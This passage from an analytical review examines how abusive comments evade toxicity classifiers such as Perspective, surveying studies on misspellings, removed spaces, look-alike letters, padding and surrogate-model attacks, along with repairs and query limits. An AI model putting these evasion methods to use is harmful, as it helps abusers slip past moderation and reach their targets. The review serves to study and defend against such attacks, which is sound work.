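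The student in this model wants only a good grade, but a troll wants the insult to appear. Deleting it would defeat the purpose of the troll's comment, just as removing the malware link would defeat the purpose of the spammer's. Someone who wrote in anger and mainly wants to take part in the discussion loses little by deleting the insult. A visible score can therefore lead some writers to comply and others to evade the classifier, and only experiments with real commenters can show how many do each.

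*Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the model to people who don't fully understand the classifier and who make enough effort to pass with reasonably high probability. This describes most commenters better than assuming perfect knowledge does, but it still doesn't account for commenters who want to insult someone.

### Revealing part of the rule

Perspective's scores were public, but its thresholds were private. In *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026) analyse this arrangement for linear classifiers. They assume that people will change their features only if the change is certain to work.

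Suppose the operator in the example uses a cutoff of 5 but announces only that it lies between 5 and 7. Cautious people aim for 7. People who start below 5 can't get there, so they don't try, and the operator makes no errors. A public cutoff of 7 would work equally well. Hikri and Rosenfeld prove that, in general, hiding only the threshold has the same effect as making changes harder. It can discourage gaming, but it can't raise accuracy above the best the operator could achieve if nobody gamed the rule.

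A commenter who doesn't know the threshold can respond in the same way, by aiming for a score of 0.3 instead of 0.65. This is a burden for someone trying to keep a blunt but fair criticism, but a troll using a simple disguise may only need to change one more word.

Other kinds of partial secrecy can help more. An operator might publish several possible classifiers and use only one. In a simulation that Hikri and Rosenfeld designed to show the effect, accuracy was 88.4 per cent with one known classifier, 94.5 per cent with two candidates and 99.2 per cent with three. The extra candidates deterred undeserving people who could have satisfied the real classifier but not every candidate. In a second test, with employment data from Alabama and simulated responses, accuracy rose as the operator was allowed to hide more, then levelled off before the operator had hidden all it was allowed to. Neither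 full openness nor full secrecy was best. But the result depends on people being cautious, and a troll who loses nothing when a site blocks a comment can risk guessing wrong.

Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Strategic Classification*, assume instead that people weigh their chances of passing. In one of their examples, people are spread evenly from 0 to 2, and only those at 1.9 or above deserve to pass. People gain 1 by passing and lose an amount equal to the distance they move. The best public cutoff is 2. Everyone from 1 upwards can reach it without losing more than they gain, so 45 per cent of people pass undeservedly and accuracy is 55 per cent.

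Now suppose the operator says only that the cutoff is either 1.8 or 2, and people think there is a 90 per cent chance that it is 1.8 and a 10 per cent chance that it is 2. For someone at 1.5, moving to 1.8 is worth 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, while moving to 2 is worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. This person stops at 1.8 and fails, because the actual cutoff is 2. Someone at 1.95 moves to 2, because the extra 10 per cent chance of passing is worth more than the 0.05 move. Only the deserving reach 2, and accuracy rises to 100 per cent.

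The operator hasn't lied, but the scheme works only because people are mostly wrong about the cutoff and the operator knows it. The mistake probably wouldn't last on a busy site, where people would soon notice that 1.8 never passes. Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, model people who update their beliefs as they watch decisions. If those decisions are enough to identify the classifier, the outcome should approach that of full disclosure as people observe more of them.

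An operator can keep people guessing by changing the classifier, but this can also lead to more mistakes. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) considers people who see only past versions and respond to a weighted average of them. Each step back in time multiplies a version's weight by γ, a number between 0 and 1. In the worst case, hiding the current version can multiply the operator's mistakes by about 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9. In other cases, the multiplier is the largest number of different starting points from which people can end up looking the same. For comments, that number could be very large.

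These bounds describe the worst-case sequence of people and assume that the operator learns the right answer after every decision. A comment site usually doesn't learn this, because people may never review the comments that its software approves.

### The arguments over secrecy

Operators often defend secrecy by citing Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being good once people aim for it. Hardt and colleagues answer that secrecy "is not a robust solution to the problem", because information leaks out and outsiders can often work out a classifier from its decisions. For example, Ghalme and colleagues report that volunteers in Germany pooled their own data to reverse-engineer SCHUFA's secret credit-scoring formula.

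Secrecy can help even if the secret will eventually leak. Without scores, an attacker has to post comments to see which get through, which is slower and riskier. Hardt and colleagues themselves allow that secrecy may sometimes be necessary for good performance. If simple disguises can fool a site's classifier, hiding the score delays attackers, which is useful if the site uses that time to find and fix the weaknesses.

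Companies also have legal and commercial reasons for secrecy. Cohen and colleagues mention trade secrets, which the makers of American credit scores invoke, and data-protection law. Neither requires complete secrecy. A lender can say that it ignores collateral without publishing its formula, and a site can withhold its training comments and still tell writers how it rates their own. But giving exact scores to anyone who asks weakens a trade secret, because the scores make the model easier to copy.

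Hardt and colleagues point out that regulation sometimes requires transparency where the public interest is at stake. But a duty to explain a decision is narrower than a duty to score any text anyone submits. A site could tell a writer which rule a comment broke, and let a moderator hear an appeal, without letting the writer test the next version against the classifier.

Kleinberg and Raghavan argue that secrecy is unfair because it favours insiders who know how a system works over outsiders who don't. The loan experiment supports them, at least in simulation. In a comment section, though, an insider may be a persistent troll who has learned from dozens of blocked comments what gets through, while a newcomer has only one rejection to learn from. A public score would narrow that gap, but it would also let the next troll learn what gets through without having dozens of comments blocked first.

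## Laboratory attacks on toxicity scores

Researchers could use Perspective's demonstration page to test ways of evading a working classifier. Between 2017 and 2019, three teams lowered the scores of abusive text by altering it, and they expected people to still understand the altered text. Their methods differed in how much they depended on seeing the scores.

### Nine phrases from the demonstration page

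Jigsaw opened the page on 23 February 2017, according to the University of Washington. Hosseini and colleagues at the university tested it the next day and posted their paper three days after that. They picked nine insulting comments, such as "Anyone who voted for Trump is a moron", from the samples the page supplied on climate change, Brexit and the American election.

The researchers imagined an attacker who has an abusive comment ready and knows nothing about the model or its training data, but can submit versions of the comment and see each score. They altered nine phrases by hand, misspelling the insulting words or breaking them up with punctuation or spaces, and left the rest of each phrase alone. The original phrases scored between 0.79 and 0.91, and the altered versions scored between 0.02 and 0.20. The average fell from 0.85 to 0.14. A site that held comments scoring above 0.7 would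 have held all nine originals and none of the altered versions. More searching might have produced lower scores, because the researchers used a variety of errors to illustrate the problem and didn't look for the best one for each word.

Some changes worked much better than others. Perspective scored most misspelled or random words at 0.34, and it was fairly robust to random changes to the insults in a phrase. An attacker therefore had to use the page to find the changes that worked.

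A change to a word that lowered one phrase's toxicity score was also likely to work in other phrases containing that word. The researchers pointed out that an attacker could compile a dictionary of these changes. Anyone with the dictionary could then disguise an insult without querying the classifier. The researchers didn't report how often a change carried over or how many words they tried.

The researchers also found false positives when they negated the same nine phrases, producing sentences such as "It's not stupid and wrong". The scores fell by only 0.09 on average, to between 0.65 and 0.84. The site with a threshold of 0.7 would have held seven of these nine sentences while passing all nine disguised insults. Perspective was evidently responding more to the insulting words than to the sentences around them. *HateCheck* (2020) found the same weakness in Perspective's separate score for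 identity attacks, which was right about only 3.8 per cent of negated hateful statements, and *Not-in-Perspective* (2026) was still proposing ways to correct the toxicity score for negation.

Jigsaw welcomed the study. Engadget's *Typos are kryptonite to Alphabet's anti-trolling API* (2017) reproduced a statement in which CJ Adams, who managed the project, called Perspective a very early-stage technology that could detect only patterns similar to the toxic comments it had been trained on. Adams also invited users to submit corrections. In the BBC's *Google's troll-hunting AI fooled by typos*, Pete Burnap, a computer scientist at Cardiff University, predicted that Jigsaw would start adding such examples to its training data.

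Hosseini and colleagues also suggested this fix but doubted that anyone could train a model on every variant of every word. They proposed a spell-checker too, which they thought might cause more false positives, and temporary blocks for users whose comments repeatedly exceed the threshold. Such blocks would do little while the demonstration page stayed open.

The study was a quick demonstration. The researchers picked nine comments from a sample that Jigsaw had chosen to show off its tool. They didn't report how many attempts each change took or how many changes failed. They also didn't have readers check the altered phrases, although most of the changes just added one character to a familiar insult.

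### Six changes to seven classifiers

Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018) tested evasion on a larger scale in *All You Need is "Love"*. They rebuilt seven classifiers from four earlier papers on hate speech and wrote programs that altered the hateful texts in the test data. The programs applied the same kind of change regardless of the classifier's output, so nobody had to watch a score and revise the text.

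The programs made three kinds of change, with two versions of each. They misspelled words or replaced letters with digits. They changed word boundaries by adding or removing spaces. Or they left the abuse intact and added harmless words, taken either from a list of common English words or from the harmless texts in the classifier's training data.

Five of the seven classifiers were word-based. A word-based model has a fixed vocabulary and treats anything outside it as a generic unknown word, so a misspelling can hide an insult completely. Removing all the spaces turns the whole comment into one unknown word. The other two classifiers were character-based and used runs of one to five characters. "Colunmist" still shares "colu" and "ist" with "columnist", so a character-based model keeps much of its evidence when a word is misspelled.

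In a test of several classifiers on tweets that were offensive but not hateful, most wrongly called the majority of the tweets hateful, but one of the word-based models passed 89 per cent. It did so because it associated unknown words with harmless text and, on average, failed to recognise over 40 per cent of the words in each tweet. It had not learned the difference between offensive and hateful speech.

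The researchers measured the damage from each change with the F1 score, 2PR/(P + R). Precision (P) is the share of flagged texts that are hateful, and recall (R) is the share of hateful texts that the classifier flags. Suppose a classifier flags 75 of 100 hateful texts and also flags 25 harmless ones. Precision, recall and F1 are all 0.75. If disguises then hide half of the 75, F1 drops to 0.46, and if they hide all of them, it drops to 0.

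The table gives F1 scores for one character-based and one word-based classifier, before and after adversarial training. The character-based classifier, a logistic regression trained on Wikipedia comments, scored 0.75 on unaltered texts. The word-based classifier, a neural network trained on tweets, scored 0.70.

| Change | Character-based, altered texts | Character-based, after adversarial training | Word-based, altered texts | Word-based, after adversarial training |
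|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misspellings | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.66 |
| Digits for letters | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.71 |
| Added spaces | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.64 |
| Removed spaces | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Common words added | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| Words from harmless texts added | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.15 | 0.69 |

The other classifiers followed much the same pattern. Removing the spaces reduced all five word-based models to 0.01 or less, and replacing letters with digits reduced them to 0.19 or less. Both character-based models stayed at 0.54 or above after every change to spelling or spacing. Adding words harmed the character-based models most, reducing both to 0.50 or less.

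Gröndahl and colleagues recommend character-based models for this reason, but their comparison is flawed because the two types of model were trained on different data. Both character-based models were trained on Wikipedia comments, which averaged 84 words, and all five word-based models on tweets, which averaged 20. The training data is unlikely to explain the effect of removing spaces, which follows directly from how a word-based model works, but it may explain part of the remaining difference.

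For adversarial training, the researchers added an altered copy of every training text with its correct label, which doubled the training set. In most cases this restored much of the lost performance. It did not help word-based models when the spaces were missing, because each comment then became a new "word" that would probably never appear again. It also lowered the F1 score of a classifier that sorted tweets into hateful, offensive and ordinary, from 0.45 to 0.30 when words from harmless texts were added.

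Simpler repairs helped in some cases. A spell-checker raised one word-based model's score on misspelled texts from 0.27 to 0.68, but another's only from 0.23 to 0.43. Deleting all spaces from every text, during both training and use, stopped spacing changes from affecting character-based models and lowered their F1 score on hateful texts by 0.03 at most.

The figures for adversarial training are probably optimistic, because the researchers used the same programs to alter the training and test texts. The figures apply to a site that already knows which disguises to expect.

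Adding harmless words offsets the insult, much as in the word-weight example. Gröndahl and colleagues consider this a fundamental weakness and argue that, in principle, a writer can get the answer they want from any text classifier by adding enough harmless text. But their results suggest that adversarial training can at least partly fix the weakness, since it brought the word-based model in the table back to within 0.02 of its original score.

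They also suggest looking only for signs of hate and ignoring the rest of the text. But such a detector could easily produce false positives, because the same words occur in friendly remarks. Perspective already had this problem. Adding a swearword to "You are great" raised its score from 0.03 to 0.82, and the same swearword raised "Food is amazing" from 0.02 to 0.68. The researchers therefore advise developers to try disregarding swearwords on their own, which would help with these sentences but also remove one sign of real abuse.

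### Perspective after an update

Gröndahl and colleagues also retested the nine phrases from 2017 on Perspective. They submitted the originals, the versions that Hosseini and colleagues had altered, and new versions with both different spacing and one added friendly word.

| Phrase | Original, 2017 | Altered, 2017 | Original, 2018 | Same alteration, 2018 | Combined change, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
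| Climate sceptics as idiots | 0.84 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.35 |
| "They're stupid", on warming | 0.86 | 0.02 | 0.92 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| Liberals as uneducated idiots | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.37 |
| Nationalists as idiots | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| "Stupid and ignorant" | 0.91 | 0.11 | 0.97 | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| "It's stupid and wrong" | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.35 |
| Clinton voters as idiots | 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
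| Trump voters as morons | 0.80 | 0.13 | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| Abuse of Trump supporters | 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.35 |

The phrases with the old alterations now averaged 0.72, up from 0.14, and five of the nine exceeded 0.7. But the scores rose unevenly, with one altered phrase going from 0.20 to 0.94, almost level with its original, and another only from 0.02 to 0.38.

Jigsaw had evidently updated the model, but the retest can't show whether the new version had become better at misspellings in general or had just learned some of these nine phrases. The phrases had been in the news, and Jigsaw had asked users to submit exactly this kind of correction.

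The combined change brought all nine phrases below 0.40, the limit below which Perspective labelled a comment "unlikely to be considered toxic". Eight of them scored either 0.35 or 0.37, close to the 0.34 that Hosseini and colleagues had seen for unknown words. Such similar scores for different insults suggest that the model was no longer detecting the insults. The team's own summary, Aalto University's *How to evade hate speech filters with "love"* (2019), infers from the attack that Perspective was word-based. The results for the other classifiers are consistent with this, since the combined change reduced all five word-based models to 0.01 or less, but the character-based ones only to 0.52 and 0.55.

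Nine successes out of nine are weaker evidence than they look. Even if the phrases had been a random sample of abusive comments, a change that works on only 72 per cent of comments would succeed nine times in a row about once in 20 trials. A score of 0.35 can also still attract moderators' attention. In Jigsaw's example, a large team of moderators gives extra time to comments in an uncertain range, and eight of the nine phrases fall in that range.

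### An attack trained on a surrogate

Gil, Chai and colleagues (2019) developed the attack in *White-to-Black* without using Perspective's scores. They first trained a surrogate model on about 160,000 labelled Wikipedia comments from one of Jigsaw's public competitions. The surrogate ranked a toxic comment above a harmless one 96.5 per cent of the time, which was about as good as the best entries in the competition.

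Because the surrogate was their own, the researchers could use its internals to estimate how changing any character would affect its output. An existing attack called HotFlip does this, but it has to repeat the calculation for each change to each comment. Gil and colleagues ran HotFlip on 13,815 toxic comments and then trained a second neural network to make the same changes.

The imitation changed about 5 characters per comment and was 19 to 39 times faster than two versions of HotFlip that changed roughly 4.5. Comments full of repeated swearing raised the imitation's average, and the other 85 per cent needed fewer than two changes each. The speed would matter to someone disguising thousands of comments but makes little difference to a troll posting one.

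To test the attack on Perspective, the researchers randomly picked 136 toxic comments from data kept out of training. They altered each comment until the surrogate scored it below 0.5. Perspective's average score for the comments fell from 0.90 to 0.67, and 42 per cent of them moved from the "toxic" range, above 0.7, to "uncertain" or "non-toxic". Gil and colleagues don't give separate figures for those two outcomes, and "uncertain" covers scores from 0.3 to 0.7, so a site with a threshold of 0.5 might have caught many of these comments.

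A sample of 136 comments also has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. It is still a much better basis for a success rate than nine phrases from a demonstration page, because the researchers drew the comments at random and counted the failures.

The choice of training data probably helped. Gröndahl and colleagues had found that classifiers of different designs performed similarly when trained on the same texts, but that a classifier trained on one collection did badly on the others, with F1 scores between 0.11 and 0.51. Someone building a surrogate for Perspective would therefore want comments like those Jigsaw had used, and the competition had made a large set of such comments public.

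### Whether readers still understood the abuse

Of the three teams, only Gil and colleagues asked readers whether altered comments were still toxic. Five people judged a total of 150 harmless, toxic and altered toxic sentences, and nobody saw both versions of the same sentence. They rated 89.8 per cent of the unaltered toxic sentences as toxic, and 87.6 per cent of the altered ones.

Those altered sentences came from a different version of the attack than the one the researchers tried on Perspective. The version in the reading test changed more characters per comment on average, 8.6 instead of 5, so the comments sent to Perspective were probably no harder to read. But nobody checked the readability of the comments that got past Perspective, and these may have been the most heavily altered.

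The people in the test also judged only whether a sentence was toxic. A reader can recognise a disguised swearword and still not understand what the writer is accusing someone of. This matters more for a threat or a slander, where the details cause much of the harm, than for a simple insult.

Gröndahl and colleagues relied on psychological research showing that people can read jumbled words and words with digits in them. They admitted that removing spaces makes a text noticeably harder to read, but assumed that a hateful writer would accept this as long as the target could work out the message. The added words raise a different doubt, because the padding was often longer than the abuse. The programs attached between 10 and 50 unrelated words to each text, and the original tweets averaged only about 20 words.

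A human moderator would notice most of these disguises, so the attacks are most useful against sites that publish low-scoring comments before anyone reads them.

### What the public scores contributed

Hosseini and colleagues relied on live scores but may not have needed the actual numbers. In six of their nine phrases they disguised only one word, and the score fell from at least 0.79 to 0.20 or less. An attacker who saw only "blocked" or "allowed" would have recognised the successful change just as easily. The number would have helped more with the other three phrases, which each had two or three disguised words. Otherwise, the demonstration page helped mainly by letting anyone test phrases without posting them.

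Gröndahl and colleagues did not need Perspective's scores to design their changes. They chose the combined change because its two parts had worked best on classifiers they had rebuilt from published research, then used the scores to confirm that it also worked on Perspective. A troll who had read about the change could have used it without submitting any queries, but would not have known beforehand whether it would work.

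The attack by Gil and colleagues depended on public training data. If Jigsaw had closed the demonstration page but left that data online, the researchers could still have built the same surrogate and altered the same 136 comments, but they couldn't have seen which alterations worked. They didn't use that information, but an attacker with live scores could have kept changing the 58 per cent that failed.

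None of the three teams ran the same attack with and without access to scores, but *TextBugger* (2018) comes closest. Its attack guided by Perspective's scores succeeded on 60.1 per cent of toxic comments, while comments altered to fool one of three surrogate classifiers also fooled Perspective 23.1 to 38.1 per cent of the time. On those figures, access to the scores made an attack roughly 1.6 to 2.6 times as likely to succeed. Hiding the scores would have reduced evasion without stopping it, because even attacks using the least effective surrogate succeeded on more than a fifth of comments.

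Public scores become more valuable to an attacker when the operator updates the classifier. Suppose a troll in 2018 had reused the disguised phrases from 2017 on a site with a threshold of 0.7. Based on the retest, four of the nine would have passed. The troll could have found out which four by making nine queries to the score page, but without the page would have had to post the comments.

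## Whether repairs and newer models hold

The simplest repair corrects a comment's spelling before scoring it and leaves the classifier unchanged. *Shielding Google's language toxicity model against adversarial attacks* (Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano, 2018) puts a filter of this kind in front of Perspective. The filter searches each comment for anything resembling the insulting words and phrases on a list, allowing for look-alike characters, repeated letters, and stray spaces or punctuation. It replaces each match with the plain spelling, so "!d10ts" becomes "idiots".

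The researchers took 24 insulting comments from Perspective's website. For each one, a program made 1,000 lightly disguised versions, altering about half the letters in the insulting words, and 1,000 heavily disguised versions, altering nearly all of them. Without the filter, the average score fell below 0.5 for 18 of the 24 comments in the light set and 22 in the heavy set. With the filter, the average came within 0.03 of the original score for 21 comments in the light set and 20 in the heavy set, and no average fell below 0.7. The filter about doubled the scoring time.

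This is close to a best case, because the researchers built their list of 23 terms from the same 24 comments. The filter would have missed any insult that wasn't on the list. Swapping two letters, as in "idoit", might also have evaded it, since the researchers left that kind of disguise for later work.

The filter wasn't tested on ordinary harmless comments, so how often it causes false positives is unknown. A longer word list would catch more disguises but also produce more accidental matches. For example, "suck" was on the list, and a filter that ignores spaces could find it in "Lewes versus Uckfield". Correct matches do less harm. If someone jokingly calls a friend an "id1ot", the comment gets the same score as it would with the plain spelling. That score may be a false positive, but the classifier would make the same mistake with "idiot".

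Kahu and Ahuja (2025), in *All You Need is "Leet"*, propose corrections for several other disguises but do not test them. One is to delete zero-width spaces, invisible characters that break up a word for software but not for readers. This would not harm English-speaking commenters. Replacing Cyrillic letters with the Latin letters they resemble is riskier, because it would turn the Russian word "сор", meaning litter, into "cop". A site could limit the replacement to words that mix the two alphabets, but a writer could evade this by spelling the whole insult in Cyrillic look-alikes. If a writer removes all the spaces, the filter has to guess where each word starts, and "nowhere" could also be "now here".

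### A classifier that works on bytes

Lees and colleagues tried to make the classifier itself less dependent on spelling. Most language models split text into words or word fragments from a fixed vocabulary, and a disguised insult breaks up into fragments that rarely occurred together in training. Jigsaw's replacement model takes text as a sequence of bytes, the units in which computers store it, and has no vocabulary. An English letter takes up one byte and a Cyrillic letter two.

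The model first converts each byte into a list of numbers. At every position in the comment, it forms blocks of one, two, three and four bytes and condenses each block into a single list. A small network gives each block a score, s, for how much it should count at that position. The softmax function then turns the four scores into weights that add up to 1. The weight of block b is

e^(s_b) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + e^(s₃) + e^(s₄)).

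Scores of 0, 0, 1 and 2 give weights of about 0.08, 0.08, 0.22 and 0.61. The model multiplies each block's list by its weight and adds up the results, so the four-byte block counts most. It then averages neighbouring positions, which halves the length of the sequence and speeds up the remaining steps. A Transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, relates the parts of the comment to one another, and a final layer produces the toxicity score.

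The network that scores the blocks is trained together with the rest of the model, so nobody has to specify in advance which letters belong together. If a writer changes "idiot" to "id1ot", the blocks "id" and "ot" remain. The character-based classifiers that Gröndahl and colleagues tested had the same advantage.

### Random disguises and chosen ones

To test the model on disguised text, Lees and colleagues listed readable substitutes for every letter, such as "4" or "@" for "a". Vowels could also be replaced with asterisks or removed. A program then altered a public collection of English comments, giving each letter the same chance of being replaced. The researchers raised that chance from 0 to 50 per cent in steps of 10.

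The tests measured performance by AUC-ROC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen toxic comment higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. On a scale of 0 to 100, guessing gets 50. The byte-level model, the existing Perspective model and two others performed similarly on plain text. All of them got worse as the program replaced more letters, but the byte-level model did best at every replacement rate above zero. After further training on comments with 30 per cent of letters replaced, it recovered fully, to 86.0. A rival with a fixed vocabulary recovered only to 84.5, 2.1 points below its result on plain text.

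Random substitution is a weaker test than deliberate evasion. If each letter has a 10 per cent chance of being replaced, a five-letter insult has a 59 per cent chance of staying intact (0.9^5), and at 30 per cent the chance is 17 per cent. Someone trying to evade the classifier would disguise the insult every time and leave the other words alone.

A writer can also keep testing disguises until one works. Suppose only 5 per cent of random disguises get a certain insult under the threshold. If the attempts are independent, a writer who tests 50 has a 92 per cent chance of finding one that works (1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 0.92). In 2017, Hosseini and colleagues used the demonstration page to select disguises in much this way. Lees and colleagues acknowledge that their test doesn't represent the full range of real attacks.

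AUC-ROC is also a poor measure of how a classifier performs at a given threshold, because it depends only on how the classifier ranks comments. The program disguised both toxic and harmless comments. If the disguises had halved every score, AUC-ROC would have stayed the same, but a site with a threshold of 0.7 would have held no comments. For the same reason, the figure of 86.0 doesn't show how many harmless comments the retrained model would flag.

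Including disguised harmless comments in the extra training probably helped. If all the disguised comments in training were abusive, a model could learn to treat digits and symbols as signs of abuse, and would then flag people who write that way for fun.

Lees and colleagues did find another kind of false positive. In Japanese and Korean, harmless test sentences containing a word for "homosexual" scored higher at least half the time than toxic sentences without it.

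### Whether English got the new model

Jigsaw began using the byte-level model on 9 December 2021 for ten new languages, including Arabic, Japanese and Polish. English, French, German, Spanish and three other languages stayed on older models. To use the new model on English, developers had to request a separate experimental score. Lees and colleagues planned to move the remaining languages to the new model over time, but the change would improve results only slightly on ordinary English comments, where the new model's AUC-ROC was 97.7, compared with 97.4 for the existing Perspective and 98.2 for a version of BERT that Jigsaw had trained on comments.

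It is unclear whether Perspective ever moved English to the byte-level model. *Detoxifying Language Models with a Toxic Corpus* (2022), posted five months after the launch, still describes Perspective as a set of single-language networks derived from BERT. Jigsaw's *Research* page says the byte-level model is "used in PerspectiveAPI" but doesn't name any languages. *Digital Guardians* (2025), which tests Perspective on comments from German newspapers, also treats the byte-level model as current, but cites the 2022 paper for this.

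Perspective's English scores did change. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) resubmitted about 99,000 English text fragments that Perspective had scored before September 2020. The number scoring above 0.5 had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676 by February 2023. Either a switch to the byte-level model or an update to the old one could explain the drop. Jigsaw said it couldn't notify users of every update.

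If an unannounced update like this lowers scores and the site keeps its old threshold, some abusive comments that it used to hold will pass, even if trolls don't change how they write.

### Insults that are spelled correctly

Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of each text, according to Hartmann and colleagues, and its documentation didn't mention this. A writer could get an insult past it by starting with a few harmless sentences, however well the classifier handled misspellings. A site could prevent this by scoring long comments in pieces, but each piece adds a chance of a false positive. If the classifier wrongly flags 2 per cent of harmless pieces, and the errors are independent, it will flag nearly 10 per cent of harmless comments that are five pieces long.

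Padding can also work on shorter comments. *No offence, Bert -- I insult only humans!* (2023) tested a range of Transformer classifiers against an attack that adds words. Adding nine English words lowered one BERT model's score from 0.95 to 0.30, but another model's score fell only from 0.96 to 0.89. So some newer classifiers, but not all, still have the weakness that Gröndahl and colleagues found in older ones.

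Switching languages used to be an easy way to evade Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2021 finding that an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 while the same insult in English scored 0.97. The larger byte-level model clearly improved on the old system, with an AUC-ROC of 90.2 compared with 71.6 on mixed-language comments from Perspective's own traffic, although the old system didn't support all the languages in the test.

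Veiled insults are much harder to detect. On a collection of microaggressions and other subtle slights, the byte-level model's AUC-ROC was only about 60, even after Lees and colleagues trained it on similar examples. None of the other models did better. Rewording an insult may therefore be a better way to evade a classifier than misspelling it, as long as readers still get the point.

### Correcting for "not"

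*Not-in-Perspective*, by Michail Alexiou and Sukarno Mertoguno, addresses Perspective's high scores for negated insults such as "you are not an idiot". The researchers call inserting "not" an attack, although it doesn't evade the classifier. The classifier flags a sentence that is supposed to be harmless, which hurts the writer rather than the readers.

Their best repairs leave Perspective itself unchanged. A program finds the words that "not" applies to, splits the comment there and gets a Perspective score for each piece. If a negated piece scores above 0.5, the program subtracts its score from 1. One version then averages the pieces' scores, weighted by word count. In the researchers' example, the score for "not an idiot" drops from 0.93 to 0.07, and the whole comment's score drops from 0.80 to 0.11.

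For the main test, the researchers inserted "not" before the most toxic words in comments from a Jigsaw competition, which gave them 418 sentences from the competition's private test set and 382 from its public one. They counted any score below 0.5 as correct. Perspective alone was right about 0.3 per cent of the time, and the two best repairs were right 82 to 87 per cent of the time. Another method, which replaced the negated words with their opposites, was right 37 to 42 per cent of the time, partly because many swearwords have no opposite.

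All the test sentences counted as harmless, so a program that scored every comment 0 would have been right every time. Some of the sentences kept other toxic words, so it is doubtful that they were harmless. The study appeared in February 2026, but its web references date from 2022, so the researchers may have tested a much older version of Perspective.

They didn't test the repairs on ordinary abuse, where the method could cause false negatives. The "not" in "Not only an idiot but a liar" doesn't negate the insult, but the program might still reverse the score for "idiot". The averaging creates another weakness. Suppose the program splits a comment into a five-word insult that scores 0.95 and 15 harmless words that score 0.05. The average, weighted by word count, is 0.28, well below any likely threshold. A writer might get this result just by following the insult with a long, harmless sentence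 that has a "not" near its start.

### Language models as moderators

Sites that relied on Perspective are now looking for replacements. Staff at Discourse recommend its plugin for large language models, which they call cheaper and more flexible. A site can give such a model its own written policy, so the model's decisions fit the site's rules more closely than a general toxicity score does. But the policy then becomes part of the classifier, and Hartmann and colleagues point out that people track changes to these instructions no better than Jigsaw tracked changes to its models. OpenAI's moderation service also has a "latest" setting that lets the company replace the model, so a disguise that used to fail might start working.

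Large language models learn from huge amounts of text, including slang and bad spelling, so they may well recognise more disguises than Perspective did. But a site can't set a threshold based on that expectation alone. Kahu and Ahuja's paper appeared in May 2025, but it doesn't show how recent models perform. Its references end in 2019, and the researchers tested HateSonar, an open classifier that uses logistic regression, and an older version of Perspective.

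They altered 20,705 tweets from a hate-speech collection in seven ways. The table gives the percentage of all the tweets that moved out of the toxic range, which began at 0.66 for Perspective. The middle column also counts tweets that Perspective didn't score because it didn't recognise the language.

| Change | Perspective | Perspective, including unscored tweets | HateSonar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters swapped | 31.2 | 31.2 | 20.9 |
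| Zero-width spaces added | 46.9 | 48.9 | 40.6 |
| Look-alike letters | 57.2 | 73.2 | 47.7 |
| Underscores instead of spaces | 78.5 | 78.5 | 67.2 |
| Spaces removed | 79.8 | 83.4 | 48.3 |
| Zero-width spaces and look-alike letters | 49.7 | 83.6 | 47.8 |
| Underscores and look-alike letters | 79.8 | 86.8 | 68.2 |

The paper's headline success rate is 86.8 per cent, but 7 points of that come from tweets that the classifier couldn't score. These count as evasion only if the site publishes comments without a score. If the site sends them to a moderator instead, the disguise fails, but the moderator has extra work whenever someone writes in an unsupported language.

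Kahu and Ahuja also found that Jigsaw had fixed the disguised phrases from 2017, which Perspective now gave high scores. But replacing spaces with underscores still worked on more than three-quarters of the tweets, and a writer can do this without seeing any scores. The evidence that readers would still understand the tweets is thin, because the researchers only showed some examples to their class, which agreed unanimously that they were still hateful.

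We can't tell from these figures whether a language-model moderator would do better or worse. A site considering one could disguise some comments that its moderators have already removed, mix them with ordinary acceptable comments, and count how many disguised comments the model misses and how many acceptable ones it flags at the threshold the site plans to use. The site would need to repeat the test whenever the model or the policy changed.

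### Limiting what a writer can learn

Another approach makes the classifier's weaknesses harder to find without fixing them. Tramèr and colleagues measured the effect of rounding scores, but they were copying small models, not evading a toxicity classifier. Support for the other limits comes more from arithmetic and indirect evidence than from direct tests.

Perspective limited the number of queries per second. Such limits may keep a service running smoothly, but they do little to protect the classifier. *LAHM* (2023) reports a limit of one per second and leaves English out of its Perspective tests for that reason. Kahu and Ahuja started with 10 per second and easily got 50 by asking. Jigsaw handled requests for higher limits until February 2026. Even at one query per second, a writer could send 86,400 a day, and choosing three words from a list of 20 takes only 58. The slowest of Lowd and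 Meek's median searches, at 261,000 queries, would take about three days.

A limit of 20 queries a day would spread the 58-query search over three days, but a writer with three accounts could still finish in one, and a writer who practises on a surrogate model would avoid the limit almost entirely. The limit would also make the service useless to a newspaper that receives 11,000 comments a day, unless the operator set different limits for different users.

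Rounding the public score hides small effects. At one decimal place, 0.80 and 0.75 both appear as 0.8, so the word of weight −0.3 from the earlier example seems to have no effect. The writer can get around this, as with labels, by testing words in pairs or starting near a point where the rounded score changes. Rounding causes no false positives if sites still receive the exact score. But even the coarsest rounding leaves the attacker with something like label access, which was enough for *TextHacker*.

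An operator could also add a small random amount to each score. Suppose this noise has a standard deviation of 0.05 and a writer wants to detect a true difference of 0.05 between two wordings. If the writer submits each wording eight times and compares the averages, the standard deviation of the measured difference falls to 0.025, half the true difference. The operator can prevent this averaging from working by always adding the same amount to the same text, but the writer can then add a comma or an extra space to get a new amount.

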